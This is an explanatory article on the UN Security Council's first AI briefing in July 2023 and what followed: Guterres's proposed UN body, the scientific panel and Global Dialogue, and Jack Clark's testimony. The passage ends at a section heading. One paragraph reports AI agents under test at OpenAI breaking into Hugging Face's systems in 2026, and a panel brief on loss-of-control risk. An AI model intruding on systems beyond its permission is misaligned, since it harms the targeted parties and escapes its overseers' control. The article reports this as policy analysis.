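# The UN Security Council's first debate on artificial intelligence, 18 July 2023

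## How artificial intelligence came before the Security Council

On 18 July 2023 the United Nations Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom convened it, and the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. Three invited speakers went first: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic; and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Council's fifteen members then spoke. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Guterres backed the creation of a UN body for AI and called for a treaty by 2026 against weapons that kill without human control. Clark wanted governments to invest in testing AI systems, and Zeng proposed that the Council set up a working group. Members disagreed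 about some of these proposals and about whether the Council should be discussing AI at all, and they adopted nothing.

### The Council and its rules

According to the UN, the Security Council takes up only questions of peace and security, but every member state must comply with its decisions. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit, may discuss anything. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council, and the Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Any permanent member can veto a resolution, but not a procedural decision, which needs any nine votes according to *Security Council* in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

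The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members. The president chairs the meetings, plans the month's programme and may schedule "signature events" on themes chosen by its government. Some presidencies hold none. The UN's *Previous Monthly Newsletters* list none for France in January 2024, while Guyana held a debate on climate change and food insecurity the following month.

A president cannot impose a theme, because the members adopt the agenda at the start of each formal meeting and any of them can object. *Update Website of The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, a companion to Sievers and Daws's handbook on Council practice, describes a case from March 2018, when Russia objected to a meeting at which the UN's human rights chief was to speak about Syria. Eight members voted to go ahead, one fewer than required, so the meeting did not take place. Russia also had doubts about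 the AI meeting, but no member called for a vote.

Guterres thanked Britain for the Council's first "debate" on AI, but the Council classes such a meeting as a briefing. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), which combines and updates the working methods of earlier years, sets out the formats. In an open debate, any UN member may ask to speak. In a debate, only states with a direct stake or special interest may ask. In a briefing, invited speakers report and Council members may then make statements.

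Britain planned three signature events for July. Security Council Report's *Overview* (2023), from an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, lists two of them as open debates, one on sexual violence in conflict and one on children and armed conflict. The third, on AI, was a briefing and, unlike the other two, was closed to speeches from the 178 UN members outside the Council. This fitted poorly with Britain's talk of a global effort, though a briefing can be finished in a morning.

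Outside speakers address the Council under rule 39 of its provisional rules of procedure, which allows it to invite UN officials or "other persons, whom it considers competent for the purpose", to supply information or other assistance. In practice the president proposes the speakers, and they speak unless somebody objects. An objection can lead to a vote, in which the invitation needs nine votes in favour.

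The Council almost never rejects a proposed speaker. Sievers and Daws, writing in October 2020, counted three votes in its history that had kept out someone proposed explicitly under rule 39. The most recent was that same month, when Russia held the presidency and wanted José Bustani, a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, to speak on Syria. Britain led the objection, and the invitation got three votes in favour. Nobody objected to Clark or Zeng, so Clark, a company executive, addressed the Council under the same rule that it uses for UN officials.

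### Britain's campaign

OpenAI, an American company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Carter, in *Foreign Secretary to Chair First UN Security Council Session on AI*, traced the new interest among governments and regulators to that release. Guterres told the Council that the program had reached 100 million users in two months. Brazil's representative read out an opening paragraph, then said that ChatGPT had written it. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister assured his colleagues that only humans had worked on his speech.

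Warnings followed the enthusiasm within months, many from the people building the technology. Newsday's *UN council to hold first meeting on potential threats of artificial intelligence* (2023), an Associated Press report, describes several. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that government intervention would be critical. He proposed an American or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could revoke those licences. In June Guterres said that the alarm bells over the newest AI were "deafening" and loudest from its developers, and that scientists and experts had compared the danger to nuclear war. On 14 June European Union lawmakers approved a comprehensive set of rules for AI, one of the main steps towards making them law.

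The British government wanted a leading role in governing AI. On 29 March it had published a white paper on regulating the technology. *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023), published by PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, summarised the white paper's five principles: AI systems should be safe and secure, they should be explainable, they should treat people fairly, someone should be accountable for them, and people should be able to contest what they do and obtain redress. The government suggested that each industry apply its existing regulations, and proposed no general AI law to enforce the principles.

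On 7 June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety later in the year. The government had also put an initial £100 million into a new taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT.

The Council presidency came at a convenient time for Britain. Security Council Report judged that the AI meeting appeared to be part of this wider campaign, and the British announcements support this. The UK government's *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation to manage the global implications*, a press release issued on the day of the meeting, presented the session as coming ahead of the summit and devoted much of its text to Britain's standing in AI. The day before, the UK government's *Foreign Secretary to focus on AI and Russia during UN presidency* had called the country a "world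 leader in AI" and said that it ranked third globally "across several metrics", without naming them. It also said that the AI sector contributed £3.7 billion to the economy and employed more than 50,000 people. *UN Security Council to hold first talks on AI risks* (2023), a news agency preview, described Britain as seeking a global leadership role in AI regulation.

Britain may have wanted credit for starting the discussion, which would help explain why its stated aims were so modest, but it could also have wanted the discussion to be serious. James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, told PassBlue on 27 June that his country wanted "a serious discussion" of AI's opportunities and risks, and of how international cooperation could promote safe and responsible use. The interview's headline referred to "global oversight", which went well beyond anything Kariuki said in it.

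His superior, Barbara Woodward, presented the July programme to reporters on 3 July. According to the UN summary of her press conference, she wanted to encourage a multilateral approach because no country could manage AI alone. She said the technology could help close the gap between developing and developed countries. To illustrate the risks, she asked reporters to imagine unregulated autonomous weapons, or AI in control of nuclear weapons. She told the Associated Press that the meeting was a chance for the fifteen members to hear experts and begin a discussion, and did not suggest that the Council should decide anything.

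Woodward also said, in UNifeed's *UN / UK Presser* (2023), that Britain was bringing AI to the Council "for the very first time". That is true only of formal meetings devoted to AI. The Council had held meetings on cybersecurity in June 2021, technology in peacekeeping in August 2021, and technology and security in May 2022, and AI had come up in some of them. China, with Kenya and Mexico, had also organised an informal meeting on emerging technologies in May 2021 under the Arria formula, which lets Council members meet and hear outsiders without convening the Council itself. On 18 July, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, cited that meeting as the first time AI had come before the Council.

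### The concept note

A presidency usually circulates a concept note before a thematic meeting, setting out the theme and the questions it would like members to address. Woodward (2023) sent Guterres a note of about three pages in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*. The UN issued it as an official document on 17 July, the day before the meeting.

Britain's note first described how the technology had changed. Older AI systems carried out specific tasks, while the new models, trained on very large sets of data, can handle many tasks and can take in and produce images and speech as well as text. The note also cited a Bloomberg forecast that the market for generative AI would grow from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion by 2032.

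Most of the opportunities concern the UN's own work. AI might improve early warning of conflict, detect ceasefire breaches in real time and make mine clearance more accurate. UN mediators had been exploring its use to consult large groups at once in their own dialects. The UN refugee agency's Project Jetson tried to forecast where people would flee so that aid could arrive earlier. Britain also saw uses for AI in monitoring sanctions and checking the spread of dangerous weapons. The remaining examples (drug discovery, weather prediction, fraud detection and personalised teaching) concern economic development and are only loosely linked to peace and security.

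The note is broader and vaguer on risks. Britain gave one sentence to leading experts' warning that more general AI systems, which nobody had yet developed, could endanger humanity. It then named "AI frontier risks", meaning dangers that come with the newest capabilities: the overlap of AI and biology, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction.

Britain discussed disinformation in the most detail. It warned that realistic fake images, video and audio could spread fear during a conflict or disrupt an election, and cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of UN peacekeepers said false information severely affected their work and threatened their safety. The last risk on the list is that attackers can hijack, manipulate or shut down AI systems themselves.

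The note does not mention autonomous weapons or AI control of nuclear weapons, the examples Woodward had given reporters of what could go wrong. The closest passage is a general remark that widespread military use of AI will change the nature of armed conflict and brings both risks and opportunities. Britain may have hoped to keep the discussion away from the long and unresolved argument over autonomous weapons, but Guterres, Zeng and most of the members brought them up.

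Britain saw a modest role for the Council. Members could champion the use of AI in preventing conflict, give civil society experts a platform, and affirm the importance of international cooperation and human rights. They could also take account of AI "in relevant mandates and resolutions". Only this last suggestion involves the Council's real powers, since the Council uses mandates and resolutions to direct peacekeeping missions and bind states. Britain did not specify which mandates it meant.

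The note closes its argument with three guiding questions:

- How can Council members promote the safe and responsible development of AI while seizing its benefits for sustainable development?
- How can AI strengthen the UN's tools for peace and security, and what protections might UN peace operations need against its effects?
- How can the Council better monitor and prevent the risk that AI makes conflict and instability worse?

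Britain raised the question of monitoring and prevention in its note but proposed no report, committee or follow-up meeting through which the Council might do this monitoring. Russia's representative complained at the meeting that the note contained no concrete argument connecting AI with peace and security.

### The meeting of 18 July

Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a forecast posted on 2 July, named Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, a co-founder of the Chinese investment firm Sinovation Ventures, as the experts expected to address the Council. It also predicted that the meeting would produce no resolution or agreed statement. Britain had still announced no names when Woodward met the press on 3 July. Her letter of 14 July listed Clark and Zeng, the two experts who eventually spoke. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence: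 High-level Briefing* (2023), a preview published on 17 July, listed them too. Neither the preview nor the British press releases explained the change.

After the replacement, the plan still paired a speaker from a leading Western AI company with one from China. But Lee was an investor, while Zeng worked for a state academy. The British government also introduced Zeng as co-director of a China-UK research centre on AI ethics and governance. Neither man came from the kind of civil society group that the concept note said the Council could give a platform to.

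Cleverly, who had led a Council session on Russia's war in Ukraine the day before, opened the meeting at 10.05 a.m. He gave Britain's statement after Guterres, Clark and Zeng had spoken. He set out four principles, that AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient, and repeated the invitation to the autumn summit.

Three more governments had sent ministers, all of them below the rank of foreign minister, and they took the next places. None of the other four permanent members sent one. The members spoke in this order:

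| Order | Member | Seat | Speaker | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United Kingdom | Permanent | Cleverly | Foreign secretary |
| 2 | Japan | Elected | Takei | State minister for foreign affairs |
| 3 | Mozambique | Elected | Gonçalves | Deputy foreign minister |
| 4 | United Arab Emirates | Elected | Sharaf | Assistant minister for advanced science and technology |
| 5 | China | Permanent | Zhang Jun | Diplomat |
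| 6 | United States | Permanent | DeLaurentis | Diplomat |
| 7 | Brazil | Elected | França Danese | Diplomat |
| 8 | Switzerland | Elected | Baeriswyl | Diplomat |
| 9 | Ghana | Elected | Agyeman | Diplomat |
| 10 | France | Permanent | De Rivière | Diplomat |
| 11 | Ecuador | Elected | Pérez Loose | Diplomat |
| 12 | Malta | Elected | Frazier | Diplomat |
| 13 | Gabon | Elected | Ngyema Ndong | Diplomat |
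| 14 | Albania | Elected | Hoxha | Diplomat |
| 15 | Russia | Permanent | Polyanskiy | Diplomat |

Woodward had taken over the chair by the time Albania spoke. The meeting ended at 12.15 p.m. after 130 minutes, though the British government had advertised ninety. The eighteen speeches averaged about seven minutes each, somewhat over the five that the Council encourages. Some members referred to what the briefers had said. Switzerland's Pascale Baeriswyl, for instance, quoted Zeng's demand that AI should never pretend to be human. But no member made a second statement, and nobody gave Clark or Zeng the floor again to answer.

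## Guterres's proposal for a United Nations body on AI

António Guterres spoke first on 18 July and made the largest institutional proposal of the morning, a new UN body to help govern AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) led up to the proposal by describing how new the technology was, then why governments would struggle to control it, and finally why the UN should lead the attempt.

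### The case for a global approach

Guterres called generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, "a radical advance in its capabilities". He had told the General Assembly six years earlier that AI would have a dramatic effect on development, work and society, but the newest systems had still shocked and impressed him. To show how quickly the technology was spreading, he said that printed books took more than fifty years to become widely available across Europe, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. He also quoted a finance-industry estimate that AI could add $10 trillion to $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and said that even the designers had no idea where their breakthrough might lead.

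The comparison with printing is weak because early printers had to build presses and find buyers who could read, while OpenAI offered a free website to people who already owned computers. The figures show how fast a product spread but little about what it can do. Still, the speed matters to Guterres's case because it left governments very little time to prepare.

He then listed dangers, including cyberattacks, disinformation, malfunctioning systems and the combination of AI with nuclear weapons or biotechnology. The creators of generative AI had themselves warned of catastrophic and even existential risks. He said governments that ignored such warnings would be failing present and future generations.

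UN members had met disruptive technologies before with new rules, treaties and agencies, and Guterres thought AI needed a response from all of them together. He gave three reasons why this would be hard:

- Powerful AI models are already widely available to the public.
- People can move AI tools around the world and leave very little trace, which is not true of nuclear material or of chemical and biological agents.
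- Private companies lead the field to an extent that has few parallels in other strategic technologies.

All three points were sound in 2023, though the one about availability covers two situations. A company that offers a model through its own website can restrict or withdraw it, but once people have downloaded a model and run it on their own machines, nobody can withdraw those copies.

Guterres thought the UN could build on existing work, and he listed several "entry points". Governments had agreed guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2018 and 2019. UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, had adopted recommendations on the ethics of AI in 2021. The UN's counter-terrorism office and its crime research institute had advised states on how terrorists might use AI. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, ran the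 annual "AI for Good" summits. None of this obliges a government or a company to do anything.

Guterres argued that AI needs global standards, that a global organisation is the ideal place to set them, and that the UN Charter's concern for "succeeding generations" gives the UN a clear mandate to deal with long-term global risks. The argument about standards has some force, since bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, were already working on AI principles but leave out most of the world. The appeal to the Charter stretches its meaning, because the preamble refers to saving succeeding generations "from the scourge of war". That may justify discussing AI at the UN, but it gives the UN no authority over the companies that build it.

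### What he asked for

Guterres welcomed "calls from some Member States" for a UN entity that would support collective efforts to govern AI, without naming the states or quite proposing the body in his own name. He named three existing organisations as possible inspiration: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear energy, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for air travel and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for climate science. His published text has "or" before the IPCC, which implies a choice among the three, while the Council's verbatim record has "and", which implies something closer to a blend. In both versions he introduced them as examples and did not commit to any of them.

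Guterres said the entity should help countries get the most good out of AI, reduce its risks, and "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would also gather expertise and make it available to governments, which he said had a huge skills gap. It could support joint research on AI tools for sustainable development.

Because the monitoring system would be "internationally-agreed", states would have to agree on what to monitor before the entity could run it. On this description, the entity would have no power over a state that had not consented.

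As a first step, Guterres announced an advisory board that would report on options for global AI governance by the end of 2023. He also previewed his policy brief. *A New Agenda for Peace* would call for a treaty on autonomous weapons and ask states to adopt national AI strategies, negotiate norms for military AI, and agree on a global framework for overseeing data-driven technology in counter-terrorism. He urged the Council to "exercise leadership" but did not ask it to vote on the proposed UN body. He pointed to the Summit of the Future, a meeting of all UN members planned for September 2024, as the occasion for decisions.

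### An inspector, a standard-setter and a scientific panel

The three models have different functions. IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. ICAO sets standards for civil aviation, which governments then apply through their own regulators. The IPCC assembles scientists to assess the published research on climate change, but does not make rules or carry out inspections.

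*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates these jobs. Its eleven authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, and its acknowledgements thank Jack Clark, who spoke to the Council immediately after Guterres. The paper cites the IPCC as a precedent for a "Commission on Frontier AI", which would build scientific consensus. It cites ICAO and the IAEA as precedents for a separate "Advanced AI Governance Organization", which would set standards, help states apply them and possibly check compliance.

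Monitoring can be mild or intrusive. States might report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO goes further and monitors whether governments have adopted suitable regulations. Inspections of large data centres, which the paper compares in part to the IAEA's work, would be the most intrusive. The paper warns that it may be harder to get states to agree to more intrusive monitoring.

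Guterres also wanted joint research on development tools. This task is closest to that of the paper's "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership that would bring advanced AI to countries that cannot afford to build it. His speech therefore combined tasks that the paper divided among three institutions. Many others also borrowed from existing agencies in their proposals. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a survey that had found 47 proposals for international AI institutions by 2023.

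Of these models, the IAEA is the least suited to the difficulties that Guterres himself had described. Its inspectors track a scarce physical material, whereas a trained AI model is a file that can be copied without removing the original. Inspectors would have to monitor hardware instead. Ho and colleagues thought this might be feasible, because training an advanced model takes so much computing power that large projects are hard to hide. But it would do nothing about models that are already public. Ho and colleagues also cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years, so inspectors would have to monitor more and smaller sites over time.

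Private ownership is a limited obstacle to inspection because governments can give inspectors access to private facilities, and the cloud computing and chip industries are concentrated in a few countries. The governments of those countries would have to agree, however, and the paper expects them to worry that rivals will cheat or that inspectors will expose their secrets.

ICAO offers a better precedent for dealing with companies, because international standards reach airlines through national regulators. According to Ho and colleagues, states also refuse flights from places that lack ICAO certification. They suggested that governments could restrict imports of AI in the same way. This would be harder to enforce than a flight ban because AI tools can arrive over the internet. A government could block a foreign company's paid service, but would have much less success blocking a file that its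 citizens had already copied. Standards also take a long time to negotiate. Ho and colleagues recommended concentrating on the advanced systems that pose global risks, but acknowledged that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available.

Scientists can assess AI without recalling systems or tracing copies, so these difficulties would hardly affect a body modelled on the IPCC. Private dominance would matter, because companies hold knowledge that they need not publish. Ho and colleagues also worried that governments might politicise a scientific body's work, and that there was little research on the risks of advanced AI for it to assess. By comparison, a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 papers and had 234 authors from 66 countries. Ho and colleagues thought the aim worthwhile in most circumstances, but suspected that smaller and less formal panels might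 keep up better with the technology.

The difficulties Guterres described therefore apply most to the most powerful of the organizations he offered as models, and least to the one with no power. He did not draw this conclusion. He named the International Atomic Energy Agency first among his models a few minutes after telling the Council that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, move almost without trace.

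### What members said

According to the UN Security Council's verbatim record, none of the fifteen members referred directly to the new entity or repeated the calls for it that Guterres said some states had made.

Many speakers wanted the UN to help govern AI. França Danese of Brazil said that only the UN could promote the global coordination needed to oversee the technology. De Rivière of France called the organisation an "irreplaceable framework", and Takei of Japan valued its power to bring people together. Zhang Jun of China supported a central coordinating role for the UN. He said that many of Guterres's proposals "deserve our study", wording that did not commit China to supporting them.

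Gabon came closest to Guterres's proposal. Its representative wanted the UN to strengthen cooperation and develop a regulatory framework with "appropriate control mechanisms". Ecuador asked for a legally binding international framework, and Malta offered to help develop a global agreement on common standards. Mozambique favoured a treaty to govern and monitor AI, but only if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. Its deputy minister, Gonçalves, did not say who would do the monitoring.

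Ghana declared its support for the Secretary-General's efforts, and Ecuador welcomed the recommendations he had made that day, but both were referring to *A New Agenda for Peace*. The proposed entity was not among the recommendations Guterres previewed from that brief. The United Arab Emirates' minister urged states to take up Guterres's lead and agree on common rules. He recalled that his country and Switzerland had asked Guterres for a deliberative group on technology five years earlier, which led to a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. Neither country asked for another body in the debate, and the Emirati minister warned against overregulation.

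The other permanent members offered even less support. Cleverly said Britain's approach built on existing initiatives, and named eight initiatives and organisations. DeLaurentis of the United States thanked Guterres for his insights and promoted an American declaration on military AI. Polyanskiy of Russia came closest to rejecting the proposal directly when he opposed any supranational body to oversee AI.

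Members generally read out statements prepared in advance, so their silence on the entity is only weak evidence of opposition. *Secretary General Proposes New UN Agency To Mitigate AI Risks*, a commentary from the Organization for World Peace, gave that silence more weight. It described the permanent members' reaction as "muted" and concluded that a single overarching body risked alienating powerful states. It preferred narrower goals on which states already agreed, such as keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Its political judgement has aged better than its evidence, part of which does not hold up. The commentary presented China as firmly opposed to anything that would obstruct technological development, but Zhang had aimed that remark at developed countries that, in his view, held back others.

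### From the advisory body to a resolution

Guterres convened his advisory board, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, on 26 October 2023. According to its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN chose the body's 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations. They met in New York, Geneva and Singapore and consulted more than 2,000 people. They produced an interim report in December 2023, meeting the deadline Guterres had given the Council, and released the final report on 19 September 2024.

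The published report makes seven proposals: an international scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network to develop skills, a global fund, a framework for data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. None of these is an agency. The advisory body discussed that idea separately, under the heading "An international AI agency?" The accompanying press release called for a "distributed architecture" for governing AI, whereas Guterres had welcomed the idea of a single entity fourteen months earlier.

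Governments moved quickly on two of the seven recommendations. On 22 September 2024, three days after the report came out, they adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus at the Summit of the Future. In it they decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance. They then took eleven months to agree on the details. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, created both institutions.

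The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They synthesise existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add shorter briefs on specific subjects. The resolution gives them no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records.

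The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It lasts at most two days and takes place alongside other UN conferences, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its co-chairs write a summary. UN staff must support both institutions from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations.

The resolution also limits both institutions to the "non-military domain", although Guterres had made his case to the Security Council, which is responsible for peace and security, and had warned it about both military and civilian uses of AI.

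As of December 2026, only one of Guterres's three models, the climate panel, has a counterpart for AI at the UN; the General Assembly has created nothing like the IAEA or ICAO. This outcome fits Natorski's broader finding that states bring companies and experts into discussions of AI but keep the decisions for themselves, because a panel that describes risks takes no decisions away from states.

The AI panel only partly resembles the climate panel, the IPCC. *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described the differences. Its author, Tony Oweke, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Governments help to choose the questions that the IPCC examines, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and each cycle takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every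 year, and no assembly of governments oversees it. Developing countries had wanted governments to have a modest way to guide the panel, but richer countries opposed this.

This design addresses two concerns that Ho and colleagues raised in 2023, that a scientific body would be too slow and that governments would politicise it. The drawback is that governments can disown the AI panel's work more easily than an IPCC summary, because they approve the summary but not the panel's work. The panel is also not necessarily independent of industry. Oweke noted that four of its forty experts have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

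### The panel and the Dialogue at work

The United States had come to oppose the project by the time the panel needed members. At a Council debate on AI in September 2025, summarised in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, the American representative said that his country "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Guterres's list of experts reached the General Assembly on 12 February 2026, and the United States demanded a recorded vote.

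The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" and told the UN to concentrate on its core missions, including peace and security. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian nominee who, it said, managed a leading state-owned bank.

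America's allies voted for the panel, as did China and Russia, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. Russia's vote is consistent with its position in 2023, since the panel only writes reports and has no oversight powers. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no recorded vote, so the margin overstates how many governments actively wanted the panel. The United States' opposition is a more serious weakness, because many of the leading AI companies are based there.

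The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its economic effects and its use in public life. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also says that governments need scientific evidence to regulate well, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The panel is chaired by the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-wrote the 2023 paper on international institutions. According to *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

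Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. He argued that governments that borrow the definition will find it harder to hold those people accountable, a concern close to Guterres's worry about private companies. This is a real risk if lawmakers copy the wording, but the report does not ignore developers. Salvaggio quotes a passage from it that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

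The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. *Dialogue as Governance* found few shared principles in the participants' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law, but the joint statement of the developing countries' Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Participants agreed most readily that everyone should have access to the technology. They said very little about where states might deal with AI as a threat to peace or security.

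Guterres again called for a global governance mechanism at the opening ceremony, as Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported. He was still seeking this part of his proposal three years after his speech to the Council.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded quickly to an incident in summer 2026 in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a thematic brief on the incident, the panel's first. The experts suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security as well as corporate governance. The panel could assess the evidence and publish its findings, whereas an agency modelled on the IAEA might have had the right to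 send inspectors to OpenAI.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The General Assembly will then review the Global Digital Compact during its 82nd session, which opens that September. It may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

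## Jack Clark's testimony on corporate power and the testing of AI systems

Jack Clark spoke by video after Guterres. He talked about the companies that build AI and how little outsiders can find out about their systems. He did not comment on the proposed UN body.

Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), a podcast interview, introduces Clark as a former Bloomberg reporter who became policy director at OpenAI. He and other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. By July 2023 it was selling a chatbot, Claude, and *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023* (Glenn, 2023) described the newest version as a recent competitor to ChatGPT. Anthropic was still a challenger to OpenAI and Google, and it marketed itself partly on caution. According to ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*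 (2023), an Associated Press report, Clark said that the company went to great lengths to train its chatbot to emphasise safety.

Clark's main message to the Council was that governments cannot leave the development of AI solely to private companies. According to the verbatim record, he called on governments to come together, develop "State capacity" and make powerful AI a shared endeavour across society. He asked them to invest in ways of testing AI systems, not to take over the companies or halt their work, and he expected private firms to go on defining how AI develops.

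### Ten years of progress

Clark began by saying that a decade earlier DeepMind had taught an AI system to play old computer games. The same techniques, he said, had since produced systems that beat military pilots in simulated combat, stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors and help design computer chips.

The technique is deep reinforcement learning. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that received the screen image, the available joystick moves and the score. A neural network, which is software with many adjustable numbers that researchers tune using data, estimated how many points each move would eventually bring. The program usually made the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes made a random one to discover new tactics. It then compared the estimate with a better-informed figure, which was the points it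 had just won plus a slightly reduced estimate of the best it could do from the new position. The program made small adjustments to the network to narrow the gap, and repeated this process over millions of frames.

The DeepMind program outscored an expert human at three of seven games, including Pong, but remained far behind at Space Invaders, the other game Clark named. Clark accurately said only that the research showed how to teach a system to play.

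His air combat example matches a competition that DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran in August 2020. A program by a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five fights. The conditions favoured the program, because it received exact information about its opponent's position, which no pilot has in the air, and it won by firing head-on at close range, a manoeuvre that safety rules forbid in training flights. Clark did say that he was describing simulations.

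*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that was trained in a simulator and then controlled the magnetic coils of a research fusion reactor in Lausanne. The network held the plasma in several shapes, in experiments lasting a couple of seconds. This was an advance in control, though the reactor is small and does not produce power.

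The chip example is the disputed one. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that a Google system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt as much of the method as they could and found, in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, that an older search method and a commercial design tool often gave better layouts. Google's researchers replied that the critics had used too little computing power and skipped the training on earlier chips that the method depends on. They also pointed out that Google had used the system on several generations of its own chips. *Nature* attached a warning to the original paper two months after Clark's speech, and later removed it and published an addendum.

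The critics had presented their results in March 2023, so Clark could have mentioned the dispute. It would have supported the complaint he was about to make, that companies know far more about their systems than anybody else does, because outsiders struggled to check Google's result when Google had not released everything they needed.

"The same techniques" is also slightly imprecise, since the later systems used different algorithms from the same family. More importantly, this history does not explain the products that had alarmed governments. ChatGPT and Claude learned mainly by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing, and their developers added reinforcement learning afterwards. The main connection between Clark's examples and the chatbots is that companies built them.

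### Misuse and unpredictability

Clark said AI systems threaten peace and security because people can misuse them and because they are unpredictable. Their useful abilities come with dangerous ones. For example, he said, a system that helps with biology may also help someone make biological weapons. Users also find applications that the developers never thought of, and a system may show subtle faults after release that nobody noticed in the laboratory. He also considered it a weakness that so few companies build the technology.

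Clark compared AI developers to people building engines without understanding the science of combustion. The comparison is fair. Engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot published his theory of them in 1824, and the engines were useful all that time, though some exploded. People who lack a theory have to find faults by trial, so the comparison supports Clark's case for testing better than it supports alarm.

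How much the developers fail to understand depends on which text one reads. Clark, in *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, published his own version of the speech and estimated that it differed from what he said by about twenty words. The UN's version differs by many more, so its editors probably changed some of the phrasing. Three of the differences alter the sense:

| Subject | Clark's published text | UN verbatim record |
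|---|---|---|
| Understanding of AI | "we do not fully understand these systems" | "we do not understand its systems" |
| Value of testing | "the most useful thing we can work on" | "a useful thing that we can do" |
| Investment | Governments should invest in better testing | Existing policies rely on testing "so that" governments can invest |

The published wording on understanding is the accurate one, because developers know how they train a model and what calculations it performs but usually cannot explain why those calculations lead to a particular answer. Clark may have dropped the "fully" when he spoke, since the ClickOrlando report also refers, in its own words, to systems "we don't yet understand". Albania's representative later told the Council that scientists and engineers often do not "fully understand" how their models reach their results, which is closer to Clark's published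 text.

On the value of testing, the press report supports Clark's version, since it also has "most useful". The most serious change is to his request for investment. Clark had argued that governments should pay for better tests because the European Union, China, the United States and Britain all relied on testing in their plans for AI. In the official record, the sentence barely makes sense and contains no recommendation. Someone who read only the record could miss the one thing he asked governments to do, although his closing warning about failing to "invest in that" is still there.

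### Labour for sale

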